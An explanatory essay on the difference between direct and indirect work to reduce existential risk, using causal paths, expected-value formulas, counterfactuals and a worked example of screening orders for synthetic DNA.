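# Direct and indirect action to reduce existential risk

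## What makes an action direct or indirect

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the standard examples. Direct action changes the danger itself in few causal steps, for instance by designing a safeguard for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Indirect action lowers the risk through further steps, usually by changing other people's knowledge, abilities or incentives. Examples include training the engineer who will design the safeguard, paying her salary, and finding out whether the laboratory needs a different safeguard.

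### Existential risk and its reduction

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted by Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity*). An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Extinction is the clearest example, but *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes others in which humans survive. One is a permanent global totalitarian regime. Another is a worthless future in which an AI with the wrong goals holds all the power and conserves our species much as we conserve giant pandas. Not every extinction is a catastrophe in this sense, either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that the laws of physics make humanity's extinction inevitable, so only a premature end matters, and that equally intelligent and sentient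 successors could replace *Homo sapiens* without any great loss. She ends up close to defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She deliberately leaves "large" vague, but would accept 90% and thinks 50% is also reasonable.

Nobody knows beforehand exactly what an action will do to a risk, so expected risk reduction is the average reduction across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A grant with a 10% chance of lowering a risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 5% chance of raising it by 0.1 points has an expected risk reduction of 0.015 points. Effects that nobody could foresee cancel out in this average. In an example from Greaves, helping a stranger across the road leads, by a chain of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Leaving the stranger on the kerb could just as easily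 lead to one, so the possibility gives no reason to do either.

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a donor pays for a vaccine plant that the government would have built a year later, the counterfactual effect is one extra year of vaccine production.

*Beyond Existential Risk* puts both ideas into one formula. It compares an action x with a baseline b, in which the person simply wastes the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The gain from the action is then

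(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

The first term is the value of reducing existential risk. The second is the value gained or lost by making a surviving future better or worse, and it can be larger. In the paper's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If a surviving future is worth 100 without that government, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so creating the government is a mistake even though it reduces existential risk. Direct and indirect work can both change either term, so comparing them only by their effect on risk leaves out the second.

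### Steps and paths

A causal step is one uncertain event that must happen for an action to have its effect. A causal path is one complete chain of steps from the action to a change in risk. An action can have many steps and few paths, or the reverse, but people often confuse the two counts.

"Direct" and "indirect" refer to the number of steps between an action and its effect, while "targeted" (or "narrow") and "broad" refer to the number of paths by which the action could have that effect. It is better to keep these two pairs of words separate, though one pair can seem enough when the distinctions coincide. They do in the first two examples in *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an EA Forum reference page for the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out which ways of helping others do the most good). Bed nets save lives in one way and in a few steps: a charity distributes the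 net, a family hangs it, and the net keeps the mosquitoes off. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk in countless ways, each involving a long sequence of events.

| | Few paths (targeted) | Many paths (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| **Few steps (direct)** | Designing a way to confine one type of AI system | Storing food that would keep people alive after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption |
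| **Many steps (indirect)** | Paying for one student's doctorate in the hope that she later solves one known problem in confining AI | Promoting peace |

The food store is the least familiar combination, with paths that are short but numerous. On each path, a disaster ruins the harvests and survivors eat from the store, and there is a separate path for every disaster that could ruin the harvests.

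Some of the literature uses "broad" in an older sense. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom the EA Forum page quotes, describes broad interventions as ones that "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects", and targeted ones as aiming at more specific effects. His doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), lists the distinction among its key concepts. The distinction depends on what the person acting can foresee rather than on the number of paths, so an action with twenty well-mapped paths is broad by the count but arguably targeted by Beckstead's test. The historical arguments for broad interventions, which stress how little anyone in 1500 could have predicted about today, rely on his sense of the word.

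### How to count a step

Robert Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, suspected that effective altruists were using "broad" and "narrow" to mean several different things. They called cash transfers to the poor, prediction markets and the study of mathematics "broad", and they called answering one technical question about AI, or trying to stop a war between India and Pakistan, "narrow". Wiblin proposed drawing causal diagrams to separate the meanings.

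He came up with six. Two of them are the length of the path and the number of paths. The other four concern

- whether a path works in many possible futures or only in one unlikely future;
- how many of its steps are weak, meaning that they may well fail;
- whether a weak step comes early or late;
- whether a few routes open out into many after some step, or many routes close down to a few.

Real plans usually combine bottlenecks with multiple paths. Lobbying for a change in education policy, for example, must first get the law changed, but after that there may be many paths to a benefit.

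All of this depends on what counts as one step. As a rule of thumb, Wiblin suggests counting anything less than 99% likely to happen as a step and leaving anything more certain out of the diagram. He concedes that this allows arbitrary choices about what to lump together. Suppose a plan needs twenty things to go right, each with a probability of 99.5% given that the earlier ones have. The plan has no steps if the planner considers them separately, but one step if the planner treats them as a single event, because the chance that all twenty go right is only about 90%.

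A commenter on Wiblin's post raised another problem. Without an agreed way to divide history into steps, it is very hard to record how often plans of a given length have worked. That leaves little besides expert judgement, and experts can assess only so many cases.

"Direct" and "indirect" are matters of degree. The number of steps in a plan means little by itself, because it depends on how finely the plan is divided, but two plans described at the same level of detail can still be compared. At any given level of detail, training an engineer to build a safeguard takes more steps than just building it, because it includes both the training and the building.

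### Many steps on a single path

In a comment on Wiblin's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) explained that he already used "indirect vs direct" for the length of a path and "broad vs narrow/targeted" for the number of paths. He wrote that indirect interventions are typically more speculative than direct ones, but that they also have more opportunities to be broad, and broad interventions are often less speculative than narrow ones.

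The student's doctorate in the table has extra steps but no extra paths, the combination Cotton-Barratt trusts least. The student must finish, stay in the field, work on the intended problem and solve it, and somebody must then use the solution. A mistake about any one of these steps can eliminate the whole effect. A direct, targeted plan also depends on a single path, but it has fewer steps where a mistake could go unnoticed.

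He would require more evidence from supporters of direct or targeted plans than from supporters of broad ones, because it is usually easier to learn how well a direct or targeted plan works. Collecting the same evidence for a broad plan might cost too much. This seems right as advice about where to spend money on evaluation, but it has the awkward side effect that a plan can face a lower standard of proof just because it is hard to test.

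A plan with many paths to its goal is still vulnerable to a mistake about a step they all share. Wiblin gives the example of a project to improve humanity's ability to forecast. Better forecasting might help in dozens of ways, but if it turned out to be harmful on balance, having many paths beyond it would not save the plan. He thinks people who favour broad, robust or short chains usually ignore this kind of doubt about the later links. But he accepts that a single path may be worth taking if it leads to a big enough reduction in risk.

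### Meta-work, strategy work and direct work

An earlier scheme, from Luke Muehlhauser's *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012), sorts actions into three categories by the part they play in a plan. Muehlhauser wrote for readers who had already decided that AI was the risk to work on and wanted to know what to do next.

Meta-work means gathering resources that will be useful whichever intervention turns out best. His examples include earning money to give away, improving one's skills and building a community. Much of it is recruiting, training, funding and connecting people who work on a risk, which later writers call field-building or capacity-building.

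Strategy work, now usually called strategy research, means understanding the problem better to see which interventions would help. One of his sample questions is whether advanced AI is more likely to be safe if it arrives sooner or later. The benefit of this work is the value of information, which is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something rather than choosing now.

Direct work attacks the problem itself, through technical research, political action or the development of particular technologies.

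Muehlhauser calls the lines between these categories fuzzy. In his example, a group raises awareness of a danger in order to raise money, which is meta-work, and spends the money on strategy work. The strategy work then shows that a particular form of awareness-raising would help a political campaign, so this awareness-raising counts as direct work.

Muehlhauser's categories also don't match the count of steps. His list of direct work includes persuading AI researchers to care more about safety and petitioning governments to regulate AI. Both reduce risk only through what other people then do, so they are indirect by the count of steps. His categories depend on whether someone has already chosen an intervention and started to carry it out, while the count of steps measures how much must still happen before the risk changes.

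### Why the difference matters

For someone who counts only consequences, the distinction doesn't matter morally. Beckstead takes this approach in his thesis, using words such as "better" only for good and bad consequences for the world and leaving other moral considerations aside. If building a safeguard and persuading someone else to build it would each lower the risk by one in a million, at the same cost and with the same side effects, the two actions are equally good. The definition of existential risk refers to outcomes, not their causes. Climate policy that makes a nuclear war less likely gets full credit for that reduction in risk, even if nobody would list nuclear war under "climate". People who also feel a special responsibility for what they do themselves may disagree.

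The remaining differences are practical, and they are large. One is leverage. The multiplier of an indirect action is the amount of direct work that one unit of it brings about. Suppose a teacher spends a year training three people, who each go on to do ten years of direct work. Her multiplier appears to be 30, but if two of the three would have done the same work without her, it is 10. Direct work has no such multiplier, and its effect comes only from the hours people put into it.

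Indirect action is also more uncertain because it depends on other people's decisions, and it may not help at all. One of Muehlhauser's readers called safety promotion a clear winning strategy that could do almost no harm, but another pointed out how it could backfire. Researchers who hear that advanced AI will be both very powerful and very dangerous may accept the flattering claim about its power, dismiss the danger, and go back to building it with more enthusiasm than before.

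Actions also differ in how soon they can help. A doctoral programme that takes six years to produce its first researchers can do nothing about a catastrophe in year five, though it might do a great deal about one in year twenty. Muehlhauser, describing the work of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation, noticed that people around it who did only meta-work for a while had a good chance of never doing anything else. He suggested that people who mostly do meta-work should also give a small sum, about $15 a month, to strategy work or direct work. He wrote that human donors need this habit, even if a perfectly rational agent might not.

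## How a direct intervention is turned into indirect ones

A direct intervention needs money, people, knowledge, permission and a motive. When one of these is missing, nobody can carry the intervention out, or nobody wants to. Supplying the missing thing is then an indirect intervention. To find indirect interventions, a planner can

1. name the direct intervention;
2. list what it lacks;
3. for each lack, name an action that would supply it.

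There seems to be no standard text on this procedure, but several works describe parts of it. The Global Priorities Project's policy report *Existential Risk* (2017) places interventions on a spectrum from direct to indirect. Dismantling nuclear weapons is at the direct end. Training people to dismantle them safely and campaigning for smaller stockpiles are less direct, and campaigning for more research into existential risk is at the indirect end. The training supplies skilled people to do the dismantling, and the campaign for smaller stockpiles supplies a motive for it.

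Muehlhauser's *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* comes close to a mechanical rule. It lists ways to do meta-work and strategy work, and ends each list with the option of funding a person or organisation that does that work. The second step of the procedure resembles advice from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Its *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* suggests choosing a problem and then asking experts what most holds back progress on it.

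Most indirect versions of a direct intervention provide money, staff or permission to the people who do the direct work, study its consequences, or create an organisation whose income depends on doing it. That income gives the organisation a lasting motive to do the work.

### An example: screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order from genetic sequences that customers send them. Most customers want the DNA for ordinary research, but some sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A company that screens its orders compares each one with a list of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, a biologist looks at the order, checks who the customer is, and refuses the order unless the customer has a good reason for it, and this refusal is the direct intervention.

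The table applies the procedure to an invented country where no law requires screening, some companies screen anyway, and privacy law forbids them from warning each other about customers they have turned away.

| What is missing | Action | Input | Steps that must follow | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the direct act) | A company screens its orders | A reviewer's time | A dangerous order arrives; the software flags it; the reviewer refuses it | The buyer goes to a company that doesn't screen |
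| Money | A foundation pays a small company's screening costs | A grant | The company hires a reviewer; she refuses a dangerous order | The company would have paid for screening anyway |
| People | A university trains biologists to review orders | Teachers' time | Graduates take screening jobs; one refuses an order that an untrained reviewer would have let through | Graduates take other jobs |
| Knowledge | A researcher studies what refused customers do next | Research time | She finds that many buy elsewhere; more companies start screening; one of them refuses such a customer | Companies ignore her results |
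| Permission | A lawyer drafts an exemption from the privacy law | Legal work | Parliament passes it; one company warns another; the second company also refuses the order | Parliament never gets round to it |
| Motive | A campaigner asks universities to buy only from companies that screen | Campaigning | Universities change their purchasing rules; companies start screening to keep their customers; a reviewer refuses a dangerous order | Companies choose the cheapest screening that qualifies |
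| A lasting motive | Founders set up a firm that companies pay to test their screening | Start-up money and staff | The firm places harmless test orders; companies fix the weaknesses it finds; a reviewer refuses a real dangerous order | Companies pick the most lenient tester |

Every row ends with somebody refusing an order, so the indirect actions share the direct action's weakness: a determined buyer can try the next company. The grant and the training course increase the amount of screening but do little about this weakness. The universities' purchasing rules and the exemption from the privacy law address it, because they affect what the next company does. It therefore helps to work out how the direct action is likely to fail before choosing what to supply, since strengthening its weakest step may be more useful than adding more of the same action.

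The actions also depend on each other. Suppose a company has enough money and a trained biologist but sees no reason to turn away a paying customer. Another grant would not make the company screen its orders, and might even help it sell more unscreened DNA. A planner can check for this by asking whether the direct act would happen if only this one thing were supplied. If not, supplying it helps only if somebody else is likely to supply the rest. This is a good reason to follow 80,000 Hours' advice to look for the biggest bottlenecks rather than work through the list in order.

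Some work has an effect only if something else happens later. The lawyer's draft may go unused for years until a frightening outbreak makes Parliament want a law quickly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that researchers should prepare tools and ideas for such moments, and quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Writing the draft is a gamble, because the crisis has to come and a politician has to remember that the draft exists, but little is lost if it fails.

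The search can also start from a person or organisation instead of an act. *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, EA Forum, 2020) suggests looking at those three traits in whoever could affect the future, and at how an action would change them. In the DNA example, a motive roughly corresponds to benevolence, knowledge to intelligence, and money, staff and legal permission to power. This makes the danger of the extra grant easier to see, because the grant gives power to a company that doesn't care whether its DNA is dangerous.

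### Finding other places to intervene

The procedure starts with a direct intervention that somebody has already thought of. A causal diagram of the catastrophe can suggest others.

Convergence Analysis, a group that researches strategy for reducing existential risk, published a series of such diagrams on the EA Forum. The basic path from a dangerous technology to an existential catastrophe goes like this:

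1. Somebody develops hazardous information, meaning true information that could enable a catastrophe.
2. The information spreads.
3. Somebody puts it to use.
4. A harmful event occurs, such as the first deaths from a new disease.
5. Civilisation collapses.
6. Humanity goes extinct or never recovers.

Arrows connect each intervention to the step it targets. An intervention can make that step less likely, or change how it happens so that the next step is less likely. Researchers could target the second step by changing what they publish. DNA order screening targets the third step, for which Convergence Analysis lists restrictions on access to technologies and equipment. Options for the steps after the harmful event include developing treatments quickly and building refuges where people could survive. Seed banks could help survivors of a collapse restore agriculture.

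Some catastrophes skip steps. Military scientists who develop a pathogen could release it themselves, so the information would not have to spread. A pathogen could also escape from a laboratory by accident before anyone deliberately uses it. A harmful event could kill everybody without a period of collapse first, which would make seed banks useless.

These shortcuts reveal a gap in the DNA example. A legitimate laboratory may have a good reason to order a dangerous sequence, so a careful reviewer would approve the order, and the pathogen could still escape. Better laboratory safety can reduce that risk, which better screening can't do much about. The planner can treat laboratory safety as a new direct intervention and put it through the same three-step procedure. If it lacks trained inspectors, for example, somebody could train them.

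Working on several steps at once often helps. Suppose a path to catastrophe has four steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of all four is about 41%. Cutting one step to 70% lowers it to 36%, while cutting all four to 70% lowers it to 24%. Reaching 24% by working on one step alone would mean cutting that step from 80% to 47%, which would probably be much harder because the easy improvements to any one step run out. The paper *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, quoted by Convergence Analysis, uses these diminishing returns to argue for some spending on every layer of defence.

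A diagram arranged in order of time can hide a cause that several steps share. For example, ministers who think that engineered pandemics are science fiction may refuse both to pay for laboratory inspections and to pass a law on screening. These refusals look like separate obstacles on the diagram, but changing the ministers' minds might remove both.

Convergence Analysis did not design the diagrams for slow catastrophes such as global warming, interactions between different risks, or feedback loops. To show a feedback loop, such as a smaller disaster making governments more cautious about later research, a diagram would need an arrow running backwards. The diagrams also do not give probabilities. They are useful for listing options, but choosing between those options takes further work.

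The Global Priorities Project used lists of categories for the same purpose. Three workshops produced more than 100 proposals, and more than 50 researchers and policymakers helped reduce them to three. To cover a wider range of possibilities, the organisers asked whether an intervention would prevent a disaster or help people respond to it, endure its aftermath, or rebuild. They noticed that prevention tends to address only one risk because it has to interfere with that risk's causes. Later help tends to be useful for several risks because many disasters have similar consequences. A medical stockpile, for example, might help with both natural and engineered diseases, whereas DNA screening does nothing about a natural pandemic.

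### Effects without a single chain

Causal diagrams and the table above show an intervention as the start of a chain. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this leaves out much of what makes complicated systems safe or dangerous. Older methods of accident analysis look for a "root cause" that sets off a sequence of events ending in a failure. These methods work poorly for feedback loops and for accidents with many small causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore object to requiring every piece of safety research to show a direct link to a particular failure.

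One questionnaire that AI researchers can fill in about their own papers has separate questions on direct and diffuse effects. The first covers the main hazards, vulnerabilities or failures that the work directly affects. The second covers its effects on the conditions that make failures more or less likely, such as an organisation's attitude to safety, the resources of its safety team, the cost of adding a safety feature, and pressure from competitors.

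The same work can have both direct and indirect effects. The running example is anomaly detection, software that detects when an AI system behaves strangely or encounters an unfamiliar situation. It can directly reveal a new way for the system to fail. Indirectly, better detectors can reduce alarm fatigue, where operators see so many warnings that they start to ignore them, and can make routine inspections cheaper.

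The questionnaire and the three-step procedure often lead to the same action when applied to DNA screening. A programmer who makes screening software cheaper hasn't stopped any orders, so she would have little to write under direct effects. She could write under diffuse effects that she has lowered the cost of a safety feature. Someone following the procedure would arrive at the same action by noticing that small companies lack money.

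The questionnaire is better than the procedure at finding problems that don't look like a lack of something. A company might have money, trained reviewers, good software and a sincere wish to stop dangerous orders. But if its competitors deliver faster, its managers may keep asking why orders are late, and its reviewers may start approving doubtful matches without looking closely. Its screening would then get worse even though it has everything on the procedure's list. A question about competitive pressure is more likely to reveal this than a question about what the company needs. However, the procedure can suggest work that nobody is doing yet, while the questionnaire only covers work that a researcher already has in hand.

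Another question is how the work might bring an existential risk closer, and the three-step procedure needs a similar check. A researcher who studies the weaknesses of DNA screening could help companies fix them, but if she published every detail, she could also help a buyer get past the screening. In the causal diagrams, her study would itself count as developing hazardous information. She might do better to give the details to the companies privately and publish only the general lesson.

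In their objection to simple chains, Hendrycks and Mazeika show that it is unreasonable to demand to know in advance who will act directly and when, but not that an indirect action can reduce risk without anybody ever acting directly. A company's attitude to safety matters because, at some point, a reviewer checks an order that she would otherwise have let through. It still seems fair to ask what sort of person would act differently, and how. Otherwise, almost anything could count as safety work because it "improves the culture".

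### Supporting the supporters

An indirect action also needs support, so the procedure can be repeated. The university course in the table needs teachers, and a donor could pay them. The donor may need advice about which course to support, and somebody could pay the adviser. Muehlhauser's option of funding an organisation that builds a community already applies the procedure more than once. Research can likewise inform decisions about other research, as in Convergence's article on when strategy research should take priority.

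Each repetition adds a step that can fail, but it may also multiply the work done further down the chain, so longer chains are sometimes worth it.

The repetition has to stop somewhere, though. The Global Priorities Project calls capacity-building valuable "only because it enables future direct work". If everyone who graduates from the screening course becomes a teacher on another screening course, the number of teachers will grow every year without any company refusing an order. The course would look successful by most measures, such as enrolment and the number of graduates who stay in the field. Somebody would have to count the graduates who review orders to notice the problem.

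One of the Global Priorities Project's recommendations shows how to trace a long path to its end. The Project wants diplomats to become more aware of the policy questions raised by solar radiation management, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. Awareness by itself does not make any experiment safer, but it could lead to codes of conduct or regulations. The path might end years later, when a scientist changes or cancels a large outdoor test because of the new rules.

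Sometimes nobody can yet describe the last step. The Global Priorities Project thinks this is why capacity-building often suits new or poorly understood risks. Someone who trains biologists today may be preparing them for a direct intervention that nobody has invented yet. That plan is legitimate, but it adds an uncertain step, because somebody still has to discover what the biologists should do.

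### When a conversion is only a new description

A DNA company could list screening its orders, investing in biosecurity, and supporting responsible science as three separate achievements in its annual report. If the investment and the support consisted of screening the orders, these are three descriptions of the same action.

One way to tell whether two actions are separate is to ask whether either could have happened without the other. In the table, the company could take the foundation's grant and never refuse an order, or it could refuse a dangerous order without any grant. The grant and the refusal are therefore separate, with a causal step between them. "Investing in biosecurity" by screening orders is not separate from the screening, because without the screening there would be no investment.

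Even a real conversion doesn't produce a second refusal. Suppose a dangerous order would have gone through if either the foundation or the reviewer had done nothing. Each then has the full counterfactual effect of stopping the order, so adding their effects together would count two stopped orders when there was only one.

The same act can also reduce risk in more than one way. The first company to screen its orders may also show its rivals that customers will put up with the delay. The Global Priorities Project gives this kind of demonstration as one reason to do direct work on new risks now, even when most of the useful work is capacity-building. The demonstration reduces risk further only if a rival notices and starts screening when it otherwise would not have.

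## Adding up expected value over many paths

The expected risk reduction of an action is the sum of what its causal paths contribute. To find the contribution of one path, multiply the probabilities of its steps, then multiply the result by the reduction in risk that the path would bring if every step happened. In symbols:

E = Σ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × r

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the steps on one path, r is the reduction in risk at its end, and Σ means adding up the products for all the paths. A path that would raise the risk has a negative r.

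Each step's probability is the chance that it happens given that the earlier steps have happened. For example, a regulator may have only a 5% chance of adopting a safety code in general, but a 50% chance once most laboratories follow it. The 50% figure applies on a path where most laboratories follow the code first.

### Why the value of the future cancels

The formula gives the reduction in risk but not what that reduction is worth. If V is the difference in value between a future in which humanity avoids the catastrophe and one in which it doesn't, then reducing the risk by r is worth r × V.

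V could be enormous, and nobody knows how large it is. An EA Forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective*, gives an example of the reasoning its title rejects. It multiplies a reduction in extinction risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar by a future worth 1.40 × 10⁵² lives, and gets 3.04 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. Valuing the future a billion times less would reduce the result by the same factor.

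This disagreement doesn't matter when choosing between two ways of reducing the same risk. If they reduce it by r₁ and r₂, the ratio of their values is r₁V / r₂V, which equals r₁ / r₂. Two people with very different views of the future can therefore agree on whether to build a safeguard or train someone else to build it. V does matter when they compare either action with a different kind of action, such as distributing bed nets.

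The cancellation fails if one of the actions also changes how good a surviving future would be, which is the second term in the formula from *Beyond Existential Risk*. The paper uses this point against "Maxipok", Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Indirect actions seem more likely to have this effect. For example, promoting peace would probably change the future in more ways than improving the locks on a laboratory would.

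When two actions address different risks, r has to be the change in total risk. Suppose one disaster has a 50% chance of ending humanity and a second, independent disaster has a 10% chance, so the total risk is 55%. Cutting the first risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.9 points, but cutting the second by one point lowers it by only 0.5, because half the time the first disaster would kill everyone anyway.

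### An invented example

In this example, a person can spend a year on direct work, repairing faulty equipment in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, or on writing a guide to laboratory safety. The figures are invented, and one unit is the reduction in risk from the year of repairs. The guide could reduce risk through five paths.

| Path | Probability that every step happens | Reduction in risk if it does | Contribution |
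|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories follow the guide voluntarily | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| A regulator uses it as a checklist for inspections | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| A university builds a course on it | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Insurers refuse to cover laboratories that ignore it | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Governments write it into an international agreement | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **1.6** |

Each probability in the table is already a product. The 0.3 in the first row might come from a 60% chance that laboratories read the guide and a 50% chance that they then change what they do.

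The year of repairs is worth 1, and the best single path contributes only 0.6. But writing the guide opens all five paths, so it is worth 1.6 in total. Someone who dismissed each path for falling short of 1 would wrongly choose the repairs. Still, if the paths are independent, there is a 47% chance that none of them works and the year spent on the guide achieves nothing.

The 1.6 is too high if some of the benefit would have happened without the guide. Suppose somebody else would have written a similar one that produced a quarter of the benefit. The counterfactual effect is then 1.2. Suppose also that the guide has a 10% chance of helping a thief find a laboratory's weak points, which would raise the risk by 5 units. This path contributes 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the guide's expected value is 0.7.

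After both corrections, the repairs are worth more than the guide, though either correction alone would have left the guide ahead, at 1.2 or 1.1. The value of the direct work must be corrected in the same way. If the laboratories' own technicians would have made half the repairs anyway, the year of direct work is worth 0.5, and the guide is again worth more.

Other people's money and time also have alternative uses. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, another EA Forum post, describes a hypothetical case in which the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, spends $1 million on nets and thereby leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. The charity cannot count the whole $400,000 as a gain, because the Gates Foundation would have spent it on something else. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) calculates that if this alternative is half as valuable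 as the nets, the charity's effect is equivalent to $1.2 million worth of nets instead of $1.4 million.

The opposite can happen too. If the British aid department would have put in $500,000 without the charity, but instead spends that money on something half as good, the charity's $1 million has an effect of only $750,000. Likewise, a recruiter who persuades an engineer to leave one useful job for another should subtract the value of the engineer's old job.

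### Paths add up, but options do not

A planner can add the expected values of the paths in the table because one action makes all of them possible, but should not add the expected values of different actions that compete for the same hour.

Suppose the five contributions came from five separate projects, each taking a year. They would still be worth 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, but someone with only one year could not get the full 1.6. She could do the best project and get 0.6, or divide her time among several and probably get less. Either way, the repairs would be worth more, at 1.

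Extra options add value only if one of them is better than the best option already available. Adding twenty projects worth 0.3 each would not change the decision, but adding one worth 1.3 would. This is easy to miss because there are usually more indirect options than direct ones. Somebody could fund, teach, study or lobby for any safeguard, and the number of possibilities can make indirect action look better as a category. A long search is more likely to find an exceptional option, but it is also more likely to find one that somebody has overestimated.

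*Every point of intervention*, a December 2025 post about the risk from advanced AI, opens with a fictional professor's advice to avert disaster "along every possible point of intervention". That may be good advice for a movement with thousands of people, which can pursue several options at once. But each person still has to decide what to do with their own time, and an intervention point isn't more valuable just because others exist.

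A planner can tell a path from an option by asking whether it would continue without more work from the same person. Suppose the university in the table would build its course only if the guide's author spent a second year teaching it. The author could have spent that year on repairs worth 1 unit, so the gain from the course is 2 units instead of 3, and the path contributes 0.2 instead of 0.3.

### How chains shrink

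A long chain of steps is much less likely to succeed than any one of its steps. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is 33%. At 60% each, the chance is 8%. To match direct work that reduces risk by one unit, the first chain would have to reduce risk by about 3 units if it succeeded, and the second by about 13.

Small errors in the probabilities of the steps also compound. If a planner believes that each of the five steps has a 90% chance when the truth is 80%, she will give the whole chain a 59% chance instead of 33%, and nearly double her estimate of its value. *Thoughts on the meta trap*, an EA Forum post by an organiser of local effective altruism groups, gives a reason to expect errors in this direction, because organisations tend to overestimate their own effects and a long chain may contain several of them.

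The post also describes how the targets at each step can go wrong. A team that supports student groups might aim for more large groups, and a group might become "large" by counting students who came to hear one famous speaker. The group might then use free food and social pressure to collect pledges to give to charity, which the students soon forget. Everyone would meet their targets on paper, but very little money would reach anyone. The author doesn't think things are this bad, but believes weaker versions may be true.

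Having many paths helps with this. The post points out that if an organisation supports many others, it is very unlikely that all of them will achieve nothing. But every path depends on the supporting organisation making the others better, and it could fail to do that.

### Repeated support

Some support produces more support. A year spent training people may bring about some direct work, along with some further training by people who become trainers themselves. Let each unit of support yield *a* units of direct work and *b* units of further support. The further support yields *a* × *b* units of direct work, the support after that yields *a* × *b*², and so on. The total is

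a + ab + ab² + … = a / (1 − b), as long as b is less than 1.

If T is the total direct work that results from one unit of support, then T = a + bT, because that unit gives *a* units of direct work at once, plus *b* units of further support that are each worth T. Solving for T gives T = a / (1 − b).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the total is 1.2. The support is therefore better than direct work, though it would look worse if one counted only the 0.6 units that it produces immediately. In general, if a unit of support takes the same resources as a unit of direct work, the support is better whenever a + b is greater than 1.

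The total is 0.6 after the first round and 0.9 after the second. It passes 1 only in the third, when it reaches 1.05. If each round takes five years, the trainer needs fifteen years to overtake someone who went straight into direct work, and the danger may arrive before then.

The total is also sensitive to *b*, which is usually harder to estimate. With *a* at 0.6, the total is 0.86 when *b* is 0.3, 1.2 when *b* is 0.5, and 6 when *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum. Every trainer would then have to produce at least one new trainer forever, which is impossible because suitable people run out and *b* falls. If *a* is zero, the total is zero however large *b* is, as with the screening course whose graduates all became teachers on other screening courses.

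Both numbers have to be counterfactual, like the multiplier of the teacher who trained three people. Overestimating *b* is especially harmful because the error carries over into every later round.

### When paths depend on each other

When two paths tend to succeed or fail together, the result is more variable, but the expected sum is the same as if they were independent, provided that their effects add. Suppose an action opens two paths, each with a 50% chance of reducing risk by 2 units, so that their expected sum is 2. If the paths are independent, there is a 25% chance that both fail. If both depend entirely on the same minister's approval, there is a 50% chance that both fail and a 50% chance that the action achieves the full 4 units, which still averages 2.

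Effects often overlap instead. In the laboratory example, the regulator's inspections might only improve the same laboratories that would have followed the guide voluntarily. If both paths succeeded, the gain would then be 2 units instead of 3.5. If the paths are independent, both succeed 6% of the time, and the total falls only slightly, from 1.6 to 1.51. But if the regulator would only adopt a guide that laboratories already followed, the second path would succeed only when the first did. It would then add nothing, and the total would fall to 1.3.

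When paths strengthen each other, adding up their separate values gives too low a figure. For example, inspecting a laboratory may do little good if nobody there knows how to correct the faults found. If a university course trains people to correct them, the inspections and the course together could be worth more than the sum of the two alone.

### The next unit of work

The value of an indirect action depends on how much of it other people have already done. A sum like 1.6 applies only to the first guide on a subject. A second guide would add less, because the willing laboratories would already have changed and the regulator would already have its checklist.

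Organisations usually publish the average effect of the money they have spent, but a new donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. *Thoughts on the meta trap* uses the example of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. At the time of the post, it claimed to raise $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. It got pledges through many activities, and an organisation like that will normally fund the best ones first, so the next dollar goes to something less productive. The author had no figure for what that dollar would raise, but would not have been surprised if it was less than a dollar on the pessimistic assumptions.

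The average can also be too low. One activity may share a website or an office with another, which makes both cheaper, although the post considers this a smaller effect. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) discusses a more important exception, which is benefits that arrive in lumps. Footbinding in China had lasted a thousand years, but it ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. Anyone who judged the campaign against it by its results just before then would have dismissed it as a failure.

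A campaign for a new law works in much the same way. Most of the work has no effect until a majority supports the law, and then the full effect comes at once. The expected value of one more month of campaigning is the chance that the extra month gets the law passed, multiplied by the value of what the law would achieve. That chance can be very hard to estimate, because nobody knows in advance how much campaigning it will take to win a majority.

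### Double counting

Suppose a funder pays a recruiter, who persuades a researcher to work on a risk, and the researcher reduces it by 1 unit. The reduction would not have happened without all three of them, so each has a counterfactual effect of 1 unit. But their combined effect is also 1 unit, not 3.

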